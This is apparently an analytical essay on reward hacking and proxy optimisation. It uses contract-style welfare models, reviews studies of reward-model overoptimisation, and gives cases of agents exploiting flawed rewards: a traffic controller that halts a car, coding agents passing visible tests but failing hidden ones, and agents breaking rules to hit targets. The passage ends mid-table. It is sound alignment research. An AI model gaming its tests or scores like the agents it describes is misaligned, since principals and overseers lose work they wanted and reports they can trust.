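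Suppose correctness is worth 3 and clarity 4, as before, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 25 units of effort, the first-best allocation is 9 on correctness and 16 on clarity, for a value of 25. In the tests, correctness has a weight of 2 and clarity has none. If λ is ½, the AI spends 15.2 on correctness and 9.8 on clarity, and the value falls only to 24.2. If λ is 0.9, clarity gets less than 1 unit of effort and the value falls to 18.5. Some loss is inevitable, but its size depends heavily on how much weight the AI puts on the true goal.

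Wang and Huang propose computing the index before release to predict which qualities an AI will neglect. Engineers can often calculate how strongly a score responds to each quality, but they also need the true weights, which are much harder to know. A measured quality can get too much effort even when its index is below 1, although Wang and Huang state that it always gets too little. In the example with λ = ½, correctness has an index of 0.83 but gets far too much effort, because the index for clarity is only 0.5. A measured quality in that example gets too little effort only if its index is below 0.64.

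### Whether coverage falls as tools multiply

Wang and Huang argue that each tool an AI agent can use, such as a browser or a payment system, adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A firm that pays for five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

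The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that checking each quality takes some minimum amount of resources. One realistic test can exercise many combinations at once, as the hidden tests in *SpecBench* did, and many combinations may matter very little. Still, test coverage can lag behind program size. In that benchmark, Zhao and colleagues gave agents an average of 53 visible tests for programs of under 10,000 lines and 54 for programs of over 25,000 lines, which were about nine times as long. Wang and Huang suggest giving one model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores, but they did not run this experiment.

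They go on to say that reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing what the principal wanted, grows without limit as coverage falls. Their model doesn't support this. If the score covers none of the qualities, every effective weight is 1 − λ times the true one, so the AI divides its effort exactly as the principal would. Suppose all qualities are equally valuable, λ is ½ and the score gives each measured quality its true weight. With the square-root returns used above, the AI achieves 94% of the first-best when the score covers a third of the qualities, and more than 99% when it covers a hundredth.

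If the same total reward falls on fewer qualities, however, the AI achieves 82% of the first-best when a third of the qualities are covered and only 20% when a hundredth are. Low coverage is therefore dangerous when strong incentives concentrate on the few measured qualities.

A single overall score can be enough to evaluate all of an agent's work, because one number can depend on many qualities. If the score weights every quality as the principal does, the AI's effective weights are the true ones and no welfare is lost. The combined measure of tests and a clarity review in the previous section was a single score, and it lost only 2% of first-best welfare. Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that an overall score could suffice, and reply that one number covers only one dimension, however complex the evaluator that produces it. Such a score does steer the AI in only one direction, but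 that is enough if the direction is right. The hard part is building an evaluator that measures everything that matters.

### Whether a more capable AI can leave the principal worse off

Wang and Huang prove, for part of their model, that more capability always helps. A larger budget of effort raises every quality, including the neglected ones, though by less than it should. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a different result because their AI can degrade something that already exists. Wang and Huang's model better fits a firm whose AI writes new programs, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's better fits one that lets its AI rewrite a clear and well-tested codebase.

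Wang and Huang conjecture that welfare can also fall with capability in their setting, once an AI can weaken the evaluation itself. They suggest that an AI with low capability gains most by doing the work. As returns to the work diminish, it may gain more by producing output that is hard to judge. Past the point where it gains more this way, extra capability could reduce the principal's welfare.

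They say they have not proved this. The argument works only if the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability, which they haven't shown in general. It also assumes that evaluation gets no better as the AI improves, although a firm could use more capable AIs as evaluators. Finally, it holds the evaluation and reward fixed, but a principal who saw the danger could weaken the incentive.

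### Measured curves of true and proxy reward

Experiments can show how far a proxy can be optimised before the true goal suffers. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this training continues. Because people's judgements are expensive, a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) stood in for the true goal. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

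They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let d measure how far the model's answers have moved from where they started (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The true reward, R, followed these curves, where a and b are positive constants for each proxy:

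R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve has the same shape as welfare in the two-task model. It peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. Welfare falls because effort is costly, whereas Gao and colleagues think their curves fall mainly because optimisation leads to unusual answers that the proxy was not trained to score. For instance, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the proxy may then keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

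A larger reward model gave a higher peak in true reward and a slower decline. When the language model was enlarged from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, it started at a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation. But its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. In this experiment, a better proxy helped, and a more capable AI did not exploit the proxy more. However, the researchers tried only two sizes of language model, and they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively.

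*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for these curves in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even without an explicit proxy.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true goal. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons and used each to choose among as many as 8,192 answers. The peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons (1,000⁴). A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about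 as well, and it also implies steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues conclude that a developer should let a model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the data grows. They tested this by selecting and reweighting answers, not by training a model on the reward, and a machine again stood in for human judgement.

### Sudden failures at higher capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by training networks that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Optimising five of the nine proxies led to low true reward. For four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed a certain size.

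In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disruption, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. Motorway traffic then flowed faster and the average speed rose, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

In most cases, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even in agents that exploited the proxy, so a firm that tracked the correlation would have had little warning. The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but every method they reported did poorly on at least one task.

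These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because a larger language model in Gao's experiment still wrote answers of the same general kind, whereas a larger traffic controller found a new strategy. Four of the proxies did no harm. In one of these, a version of the Atari game that rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks generally flew better and also earned more of the true reward.

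### Reward hacking by current coding agents

In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, so reward hacking among recent coding agents does not simply rise with capability. But giving an agent more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse. Claude Code scored nearly the same on the visible tests under three ways of organising its search, and scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests under each. More capability and more optimisation can therefore have opposite effects. A better programmer is more likely to build what the customer wanted, but an agent that searches longer for a high score also finds more ways to get one without doing the work.

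Training seems to matter as well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models that use tools exploited flaws in their tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks without a single exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had an exploit rate of 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares that figure with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on scores can teach a model to exploit them, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it. The survey also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, since fooling a learned reward model and tampering with a test program are different behaviours.

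In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 programming tasks from large open-source projects, chosen to be hard, and ran each model three times per task. Gui had removed the published solutions and blocked the network. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still searched for an existing answer on some tasks, mostly the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged behaviour was a search that Gui considered a normal part of the task. Gui believes that the other models learned the habit in training environments where answers were available, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The results show how readily models look for a shortcut, but they don't measure how much a firm would lose, because the searches could not succeed.

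The pattern across tasks fits the theory of costly effort. Solving a hard problem honestly takes the AI more effort, so a shortcut saves more. A firm that judges its AI on easy tasks may therefore see few of these shortcuts.

Long tasks may add to the risk. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed known exploits in text-based games and let agents remember earlier games. Agents often needed several games to discover an exploit, and those that had used one were much more likely to do so again. This may be partly because some agents and games are more prone to exploits. But if using an exploit also makes an agent more likely to repeat it, a short trial will understate how often an AI exploits its score in months of continuous work.

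## How the best contract changes as the AI becomes more capable

In some of these experiments a more capable AI did more damage through a flawed proxy, and in others it did less. The traffic controllers learned to stop a car on the slip road after they were made larger, with their reward unchanged. A firm that buys a more capable AI can also change how strongly it rewards the proxy, and this largely determines whether the upgrade benefits the firm.

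### A model of capability and harm

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. It adds capability and harm to the two-task model. The goal is now an arrow of length v and the proxy an arrow of length 1, with an angle θ between them. The AI chooses a single number, x, which is how much it does in the proxy's direction. It earns βx, and the work costs x²/(2k), so an AI with ten times the capability does the same work for a tenth of the cost. The AI maximises:

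βx − x²/(2k)

One more unit of activity earns β and costs x/k, so the AI stops at:

x = βk

Part of this activity serves the principal. The on-target part, x cosθ, is worth v per unit. The off-target part, x sinθ, does damage equal to half of m times its square. With s = sin²θ, welfare is:

W = v·x·cosθ − (m/2)·s·x² − x²/(2k)

Putting x = βk into this and finding the peak gives the best incentive. Putting that back, with c = 1/k, gives the best welfare:

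β* = v·cosθ / (1 + k·m·s)

W* = v²(1 − s) / (2(m·s + c))

The AI takes account of its own costs but not of the harm done by its off-target activity. When k is low, those costs are the main restraint on the AI. As k rises, the costs fall but each unit of off-target activity does as much harm as before, so the principal has to restrain the AI by lowering β.

The table gives the results for v² = 2, m = 4 and s = 0.2. The last column keeps β at 0.70, the best setting when k is 1.

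| Capability (k) | Best β | Activity at best β | Welfare at best β | Welfare if β stays at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.80 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.89 | −13 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.56 | 0.99 | −1,911 |

The best incentive gets weaker as the AI improves, but the AI still does more because each unit of reward produces more activity. Activity rises towards a ceiling of 1.58 and welfare towards a ceiling of 1. Without misalignment (s = 0), there would be no ceiling, the best β would be 1.41 at every level of capability, and welfare would grow in proportion to k.

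### An upgrade without a new incentive

Suppose the coding firm replaces its AI with one ten times as capable and leaves β at 0.70. The AI does ten times as much, so the value of its work rises from 0.9 to 8.9, but the harm rises a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 19.8. The firm's welfare ends up about 13 lower than it would be with no AI. If the firm had cut β to 0.14, the same upgrade would have doubled its welfare.

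A small upgrade raises welfare even if the firm doesn't retune β. If β was the best choice for capability k₀, welfare under that β peaks at k₀ + 1/(2ms), returns to its old level at k₀ + 1/(ms), and reaches zero at 2k₀ + 1/(ms). In the example these points are about 1.6, 2.25 and 3.25. A firm that set β correctly can therefore double its AI's capability without retuning and still do better than it would with no AI, however harmful the misalignment. But it may well do worse than before the upgrade, and it could take the early gains as evidence that the old contract still works.

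In this model, greater capability harms the principal only if they can't or don't adjust the contract. That conclusion depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of activity. If harm grew in proportion to activity, the best β would not depend on capability. It would also stay the same if off-target work were merely useless (m = 0), as in the two-task model. Assuming that harm accelerates seems reasonable for code, since engineers can catch a few strange changes in a week but not a few hundred. It is less obviously right for a chatbot that gives each user slightly wordy answers.

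The model also holds s fixed while k rises. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger coding models, which suggests that s may fall as real AIs become more capable. They think stronger models are better at inferring the design that a specification calls for, but no model they tested had a gap of zero. The fall in s would have to be large to make retuning unnecessary. With β still at 0.70, the tenfold upgrade leaves the firm no worse off only if s falls from 0.2 to just under 0.07.

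### What incentive strength means in training

Most developers set something very like β, though they rarely speak of contracts. They usually start from a reference model that already writes fluent text, and train it to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers, multiplied by a weight. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call the inverse of this weight the reward strength, and it corresponds to β here. If the training reaches its optimum, the trained model's probability of giving each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

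Training matches the illustration's formula exactly if the scores of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ². Training at strength β then raises the average score by βσ², which is x = βk with σ² in place of k, so a model whose answers vary more in score moves further under the same penalty. Unlike in the illustration, the penalty is artificial, and the principal loses nothing merely because the AI has departed from the reference. Leaving the penalty out of welfare changes β* to v·cosθ/(k·m·s), which falls even faster as capability rises.

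Marklund and colleagues describe such penalties as limits on capability. In the illustration, cutting β and cutting k have the same effect on what the AI does, because its activity equals β times k. But a less capable AI costs more to run, so a principal who can cut either one should cut β.

In best-of-n sampling, a developer picks the best of n answers instead of retraining the model, and n plays the role of β. Aouad and colleagues use the conventional formula for the resulting divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.6 for 4 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000, so the incentive strengthens slowly as n grows.

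Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n increases, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. It usually rises and then falls, but it can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A single turning point makes tuning much easier. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the point at which a little more optimisation neither helps nor hurts. In one test, they made a proxy that was perfect except among its top-scoring 5% of answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about n = 50, choosing at random with a well-tuned preference for high scores gave about 10% more true reward than always choosing the highest-scoring answer. But HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge.

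Stopping training early also weakens the incentive, because training changes a model step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. It represents the AI's behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often the AI takes each action in each situation. At first, training moves this point roughly in the proxy's direction. When the point reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to turn, and each turn takes it further from that direction. If the true goal lies within an angle θ of the proxy, the developer should stop once the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy, because further steps might lead away from the goal. With s = 0.2, θ is about 27° and the limit is about 63°.

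In 30,400 runs in small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell 19% of the time. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls. But it has to guard against a fall under every goal within θ, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only where avoiding a fall is essential.

### How heavy the penalty should be

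*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) ties the penalty's weight to the quality of the proxy. It recommends a weight of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference model's ordinary behaviour. If r is treated as the cosine of θ, the weight is σ√s, which is zero for a perfect proxy and rises with misalignment. The weight doesn't depend on capability because the rule is meant to stop the AI doing worse than the reference model, not to find the best penalty strength. The paper's theorem guarantees that true reward rises whenever the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, with both measured on the right scale, but it doesn't guarantee that such a gain exists.

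The choice of what to penalise matters as much as the weight of the penalty. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the reference controller had a true reward of −72.6, and an AI trained on the proxy without a penalty had −599. With the usual penalty, which compares the AI's individual actions with the reference controller's, the AI reached −73.4, about the same as the reference. Giving slightly too little insulin is a small change each time, but over many doses it leads to very different glucose levels. A penalty that compared the situations the AI and the controller ended up in raised the reward to −47.6, close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives one answer at a time, but not for a coding agent that works through hundreds of steps.

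*GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that too heavy a penalty can slow real improvement along with the exploitation of the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two projects that trained models to reason with no divergence penalty. It also argues that the penalty is a last resort, since it limits the damage a bad proxy can do but doesn't repair the proxy. In the illustration, removing the penalty as models improve is the opposite of what a misaligned proxy calls for. Removing it makes more sense if s is close to zero, as may be the case when a fixed rule checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

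### Designing the reward as a leader's move

So far the principal has chosen only how strongly to reward a given score. Wang and colleagues let it choose the reward for every possible answer. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (whoever supplies the reward function) commits first and the follower (the language model) responds by maximising that reward minus the divergence penalty. Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, they treat the reward function as a contract. The answer is the outcome, and a ceiling B on the reward corresponds to the limit on what an employer can pay.

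Their opening example is a model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses those values as rewards, with β = 1, the probability of the neutral answer rises to only 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the developer instead sets the rewards at 0 and 3, the probability rises to 69% and the average to 1.69. Rewards that matched the user's true values were too weak to overcome the model's initial tendency to give the left-leaning answer. With only two answers, however, tripling β and keeping the original rewards would have had the same effect, so the problem in this example is that the incentive was too low.

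When there are many possible answers, the shape of the reward also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward between 0 and B gives B for every answer worth more than some threshold and 0 for every answer worth less. The threshold equals the average value the user receives once the model has responded to this reward, which is 1.69 in the example. They also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to β times B, so a principal who wants a stronger incentive without more drift from the reference must lower the ceiling B.

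Wang and colleagues assume that the leader knows what each answer is worth to the user. Their method corrects for the reference model's bias but not for any error in the leader's own measure of value, so it does not contradict the earlier result that no reshaping of the reward can correct the direction of the AI's effort.

To make the method practical, they estimate the threshold separately for each prompt, typically from ten candidates, and replace the sudden step with an S-shaped curve. They use the reshaped rewards to steer trained models during text generation, without retraining. They tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts, using two existing steering methods. With one method, the average reward on one set of prompts was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with the ordinary reward and 3.33 with the reshaped reward. The reshaped reward scored highest in all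 six comparisons they report. They left out two others, in which the underlying steering method had not improved the model.

These scores come from the same kind of reward model that guided the writing, so a model could in principle raise them by exploiting the reward model's flaws. GPT-4, as an independent judge, rated the new answers at least as good as those from the ordinary reward 67% of the time. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. The new answers also scored higher under a different reward model, but in one case the improvement was only from −4.58 to −4.52.

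In another experiment, which bears more directly on incentive strength, Wang and colleagues raised the strength of the ordinary reward from 0.5 to 2. The model's score went up, but the share of its answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. This share did not fall when they capped the reward for each token at 2. The experiment supports the claim that β can be too high, but it doesn't test whether the best β falls as models improve, because they did not vary the model's capability systematically.

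### When the principal cannot retune

The principal has to know s to choose β, and mistakes about s reduce welfare more as capability grows. Suppose the true value is 0.2 but the principal believes it is 0.05. At k = 1 the principal sets β at 1.15 and gets welfare of 0.27 instead of 0.44. At k = 10 it sets β at 0.46 and gets −3.7 instead of 0.89. If it instead believes that s is 0.8, it still gets 0.23 at k = 10. Karwowski and colleagues report a similar asymmetry in their stopping rule. The rule may offer no protection if a developer underestimates θ, while an overestimate only ends training too soon.

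Underestimating s is also the easier mistake to make. Developers usually grade a reward model by its average accuracy, but strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that errors among those answers determine whether best-of-n backfires. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for training. A proxy that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly and misjudged the rest came close to the ideal result at moderate divergence, while one with errors at the top looked acceptable under light optimisation but failed under heavy optimisation. A firm that measured s on a weak AI's ordinary output could therefore have the wrong figure for a strong AI.

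For some proxy errors, no positive β is right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible answers and a starting true reward of 0.31. If the proxy overrates rare, poor answers, the true reward rises to about 0.67 as optimisation strengthens, then drops to 0.40. If the proxy instead overrates a poor answer that the model already gives often, the true reward falls from the start. A penalty for departing from the reference model does little to prevent this, because the poor answer is already common.

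Even a supplier that knows s may have to choose one β for many customers. Suppose two firms share an AI with k = 10. One has m = 4, as before, and the other suffers a tenth as much harm from off-target work. If each firm has its own β, the best values are 0.14 and 0.70, and their combined welfare is 5.3. The best shared β is 0.23, which gives a combined welfare of 3.0. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a comparable conflict within a single robot controller, which chose among 75 candidate actions using scores for safety and task progress. No single selection strength was best for both safety and progress under every type of error. Customers can correct part of the problem by sampling more answers, but this can only strengthen the incentive applied in training.

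Finally, a reward may have shaped the AI's behaviour before the principal contracts with it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a model that learned to game its tests from fine-tuning examples written by a stronger AI. Only 1.2% of the examples contained such tricks, and nobody had asked the stronger AI for them. Lowering β in later training doesn't remove a habit like this, and a heavy penalty for departing from the reference model would help preserve it.

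A firm that rents such a model can still limit how much the model does, through a compute budget or a cap on the number of changes it may submit. In the illustration, even if β stays at 0.70, holding activity to 1.41 when k is 10 gives welfare of 0.89, the same as retuning does. But the firm needs to know s to choose the cap, just as it would to choose β.

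## Whether to invest in performance or in alignment

A weaker reward or a cap on activity makes the best of the AI the firm already has. A firm with money to spend can also change the AI. It can raise k by moving to a more capable model or cheaper computing, or lower s by paying for tests and reviews that bring the proxy closer to its goal. The illustrative model of capability and harm gives the best welfare for any combination of the two, as long as the firm resets β after each change:

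W* = v²(1 − s) / (2(ms + c))

### The return on each investment

Two terms in the denominator hold welfare down: the running cost, c, and the off-target harm, ms. Better performance reduces c. Better alignment reduces ms and also raises 1 − s in the numerator, because more of what the AI does then serves the firm. Differentiating gives the return on a small change:

a 1% cut in c raises welfare by c / (ms + c) percent

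a 1% cut in s raises welfare by s(m + c) / ((1 − s)(ms + c)) percent

The second return is larger when s(m + c) > c(1 − s), which simplifies to:

sm > c(1 − 2s)

If s is above ½, investing in alignment is always better. Below ½, the firm has to compare harm with running cost. The table uses v² = 2 and m = 4, as before, but with larger steps. It shows the effect of doubling k (which halves c), halving s, or doing both.

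| Starting point | Welfare now | Double k | Halve s | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, s = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| k = 1, s = 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.36 |
| k = 10, s = 0.1 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 3.17 | 3.80 |

In the second row, c is 1 and ms is 0.4, so running cost is the bigger obstacle and investing in capability helps more. In the third row, the AI is ten times as capable, so c has fallen to 0.1 while ms is still 0.4. Doubling k again would remove only 0.05 from the denominator of 0.5, whereas halving s would remove 0.2. In the first row, ms is slightly smaller than c, but investing in alignment is still slightly better because it also raises 1 − s.

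Each investment can raise welfare only up to a limit set by the other. When s is 0.1, welfare cannot exceed 2.25 however capable the AI is, and a perfectly aligned AI would reach that level at k = 2.25. When k is 1, perfect alignment raises welfare only to 1, and a firm starting from s = 0.1 could reach the same level by doubling k instead.

Suppose a firm starts at k = 1 and s = 0.1 and can afford four of these equally priced steps. If it takes the better step each time, it doubles capability twice, halves misalignment once and then doubles capability again, ending with welfare of 2.92. Doubling capability four times would give 1.95, and halving misalignment four times would give 0.97. The best policy keeps running cost and off-target harm roughly in balance. Welfare here means only the principal's own, whereas *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* also examines whether people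 would gain if firms cut their investment in AI capacity together.

### When the two investments have different prices

A 1% cut in s and a 1% cut in c will rarely cost the same. Dividing one return by the other gives the most the firm should pay for the first, as a multiple of the price of the second:

R = s(m + c) / (c(1 − s))

In the three rows of the table, R is 1.25, 0.56 and 4.6. At k = 10 and s = 0.1, alignment is therefore the better investment even if it costs four times as much as performance. At k = 1 and the same s, it is the better investment only if it costs less than about 56% as much as performance.

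Lowering s probably gets more expensive as s falls. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that the cost of a model's safety failures falls as a power of the number of examples used in safety training. If s falls in the same way, halving it takes four times as many examples in total when the power is ½, and sixteen times as many when it is ¼. Tsoy intends this assumption for everyday failures such as toxic language or unqualified legal advice, not for catastrophes. Alignment spending can also buy greater certainty about the AI's bias, which *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) treats as a one-for-one trade against a smaller average bias.

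Real developers may not make this calculation. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and picks the measures that add the most safety per unit of usefulness lost. The essay warns that developers don't necessarily choose this way.

Buying capability may also change s. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models this with a parameter θ, where a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by θ%. If each 1% of extra capability in the illustration raises s by θ%, then more capability raises welfare only when θ is below 1/R. With s = 0.1, this limit is 1.8 at k = 1 but only 0.22 at k = 10. At k = 10, a 10% gain in capability that raised s by more than about 2.2% would therefore leave the firm worse off, even if it retuned β perfectly.

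The sign of θ seems to vary between families of models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to hit a performance target and recorded whether they broke rules to do it. In the gpt-oss family, the 120-billion-parameter model was unsafe where the 20-billion one had been safe in 12.5% of cases. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and got worse in only 1.2%. The paper attributes this difference to extra capability strengthening whichever consideration already dominates the model's plan, the target or the rule. A firm would therefore need to measure s again after every upgrade.

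### How much performance to give up for alignment

Alignment work often makes an AI slower or more expensive to run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of agents that must explain their reasoning in a form people can read. It recommends measuring the loss of performance on realistic tasks before deciding, and looking for designs that reduce that loss.

In the illustration, such a loss appears as a rise in c. Setting welfare after the work equal to welfare before it gives the break-even point. The work pays if:

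(m + c) × (fall in s) > (1 − s) × (rise in c)

Here s and c are the values before the work. The rule is exact for large changes as well as small ones.

Suppose the firm is offered a way to halve its AI's misalignment, s. At k = 1 and s = 0.1, the left side is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so c can rise by up to 0.28. The firm should accept if the AI keeps at least 78% of its capability. At k = 10 and s = 0.1, c can rise from 0.10 to 0.33, and k can fall from 10 to about 3, so the firm should be willing to give up more than two-thirds of its AI's capability. Some methods reduce capability far less than this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

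The large sacrifice of capability for alignment when the AI is highly capable depends on m and on the assumption that harm grows with the square of activity. If off-target work were useless but harmless (m = 0), the condition would reduce to c × (fall in s) > (1 − s) × (rise in c). At s = 0.1, the firm would then give up only about 5% of the AI's capability to halve s, however capable the AI was. So before a firm accepts a less capable AI, it needs to know whether the AI's off-target work does damage or just wastes resources.

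A principal choosing between two existing AIs faces the same trade-off. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when to delegate a decision to an agent that knows more but wants something slightly different. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get 0. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain, but his payoff from opening it is randomly either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. If Bob shared her payoffs exactly, he would earn her 2.33 on average. With his distorted payoffs, he earns her 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding alone.

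In a second example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is negative, so Alice never opens it on her own and gets nothing. Bob again learns one value that the box doesn't contain. He judges amounts by their square roots, so he gives too little weight to the $400 loss. He still earns Alice an average of $22.92, compared with $29.17 if he shared her values, so his information matters much more here than his misalignment.

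Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire Bob even for a fee of $50, but that is too much. Bob opens the box half the time, so even if Alice paid only when he did, the fee would average $25, which is more than he earns her. Their scoring method is flawed because it credits Bob with avoiding losses that the fee itself has increased. Their point holds at a lower fee.

A principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision provably needs an agent whose values match their own almost perfectly. For a particular kind of task, much weaker alignment can be enough. An agent may even have options so good that its worst choice beats the principal's best. A firm should estimate s, m and c for each kind of work it delegates, because the same AI may need more capability for one job and better alignment for another.

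### Capability and alignment as complements

In the first row of the table, doubling k alone adds 0.17 to welfare and halving s alone adds 0.20. Doing both adds 0.56. The investments are complements, meaning that each is worth more if the firm also makes the other. Extra activity is worth more when it is better aimed, and better aim is worth more when there is more activity. The cross-derivative of welfare shows that this holds everywhere in the model:

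∂²W*/∂c∂s = v²(2m − ms + c) / (2(ms + c)³)

This is positive for every s between 0 and 1, so lowering either c or s raises the gain from lowering the other.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that people often view investments in safety and capability as substitutes, because safety work takes computing power and time that could have sped up development. The investments can also be complements, because although they compete for the same budget, each makes the other more valuable once it is made. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), work on performance can also change the cost of improving safety.

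Complementarity also appears in settings with many principals and agents. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure an agent's capability by the share of its attainable payoff that it gets, and its alignment by how closely its preferences match its principal's. The two can vary independently. They argue that good outcomes generally require both, and that the agents must also be able to cooperate with one another. A self-driving car may take the wrong road because it has the wrong goal or because it plans badly, and these faults need different remedies.

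### Whether two kinds of alignment work are complements

Alignment spending can itself go in two directions. A firm can measure more of what it cares about, or it can train the AI to care about those things without being measured. Wang and Huang state as a corollary that these are complements too. In their model, κ is the fraction of qualities that nobody measures, λ is how strongly the score drives the AI, and L is the value lost to misalignment. Their corollary says that:

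∂²L/∂κ∂λ > 0

They offer an intuition for this but no proof, and the formula implies the opposite of what they say. The benefit of measuring more is the fall in L as κ falls. A positive sign means that this benefit is larger when λ is larger, that is, when the AI has internalised less of the principal's goal, so measurement and internalisation are substitutes.

The two halves of their intuition also contradict each other. They say that internalisation is especially valuable when most qualities are unmeasured, which again describes substitutes. They also say that measurement is especially valuable when the AI already wants the right thing, which describes complements. But in their model, an AI with λ = 0 acts exactly on the principal's true weights, so there is no loss at any value of κ and further measurement is worthless.

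The earlier example in which the AI divides 25 units of effort between correctness and clarity shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the firm adds a clarity review that counts as much toward the score as the tests.

| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
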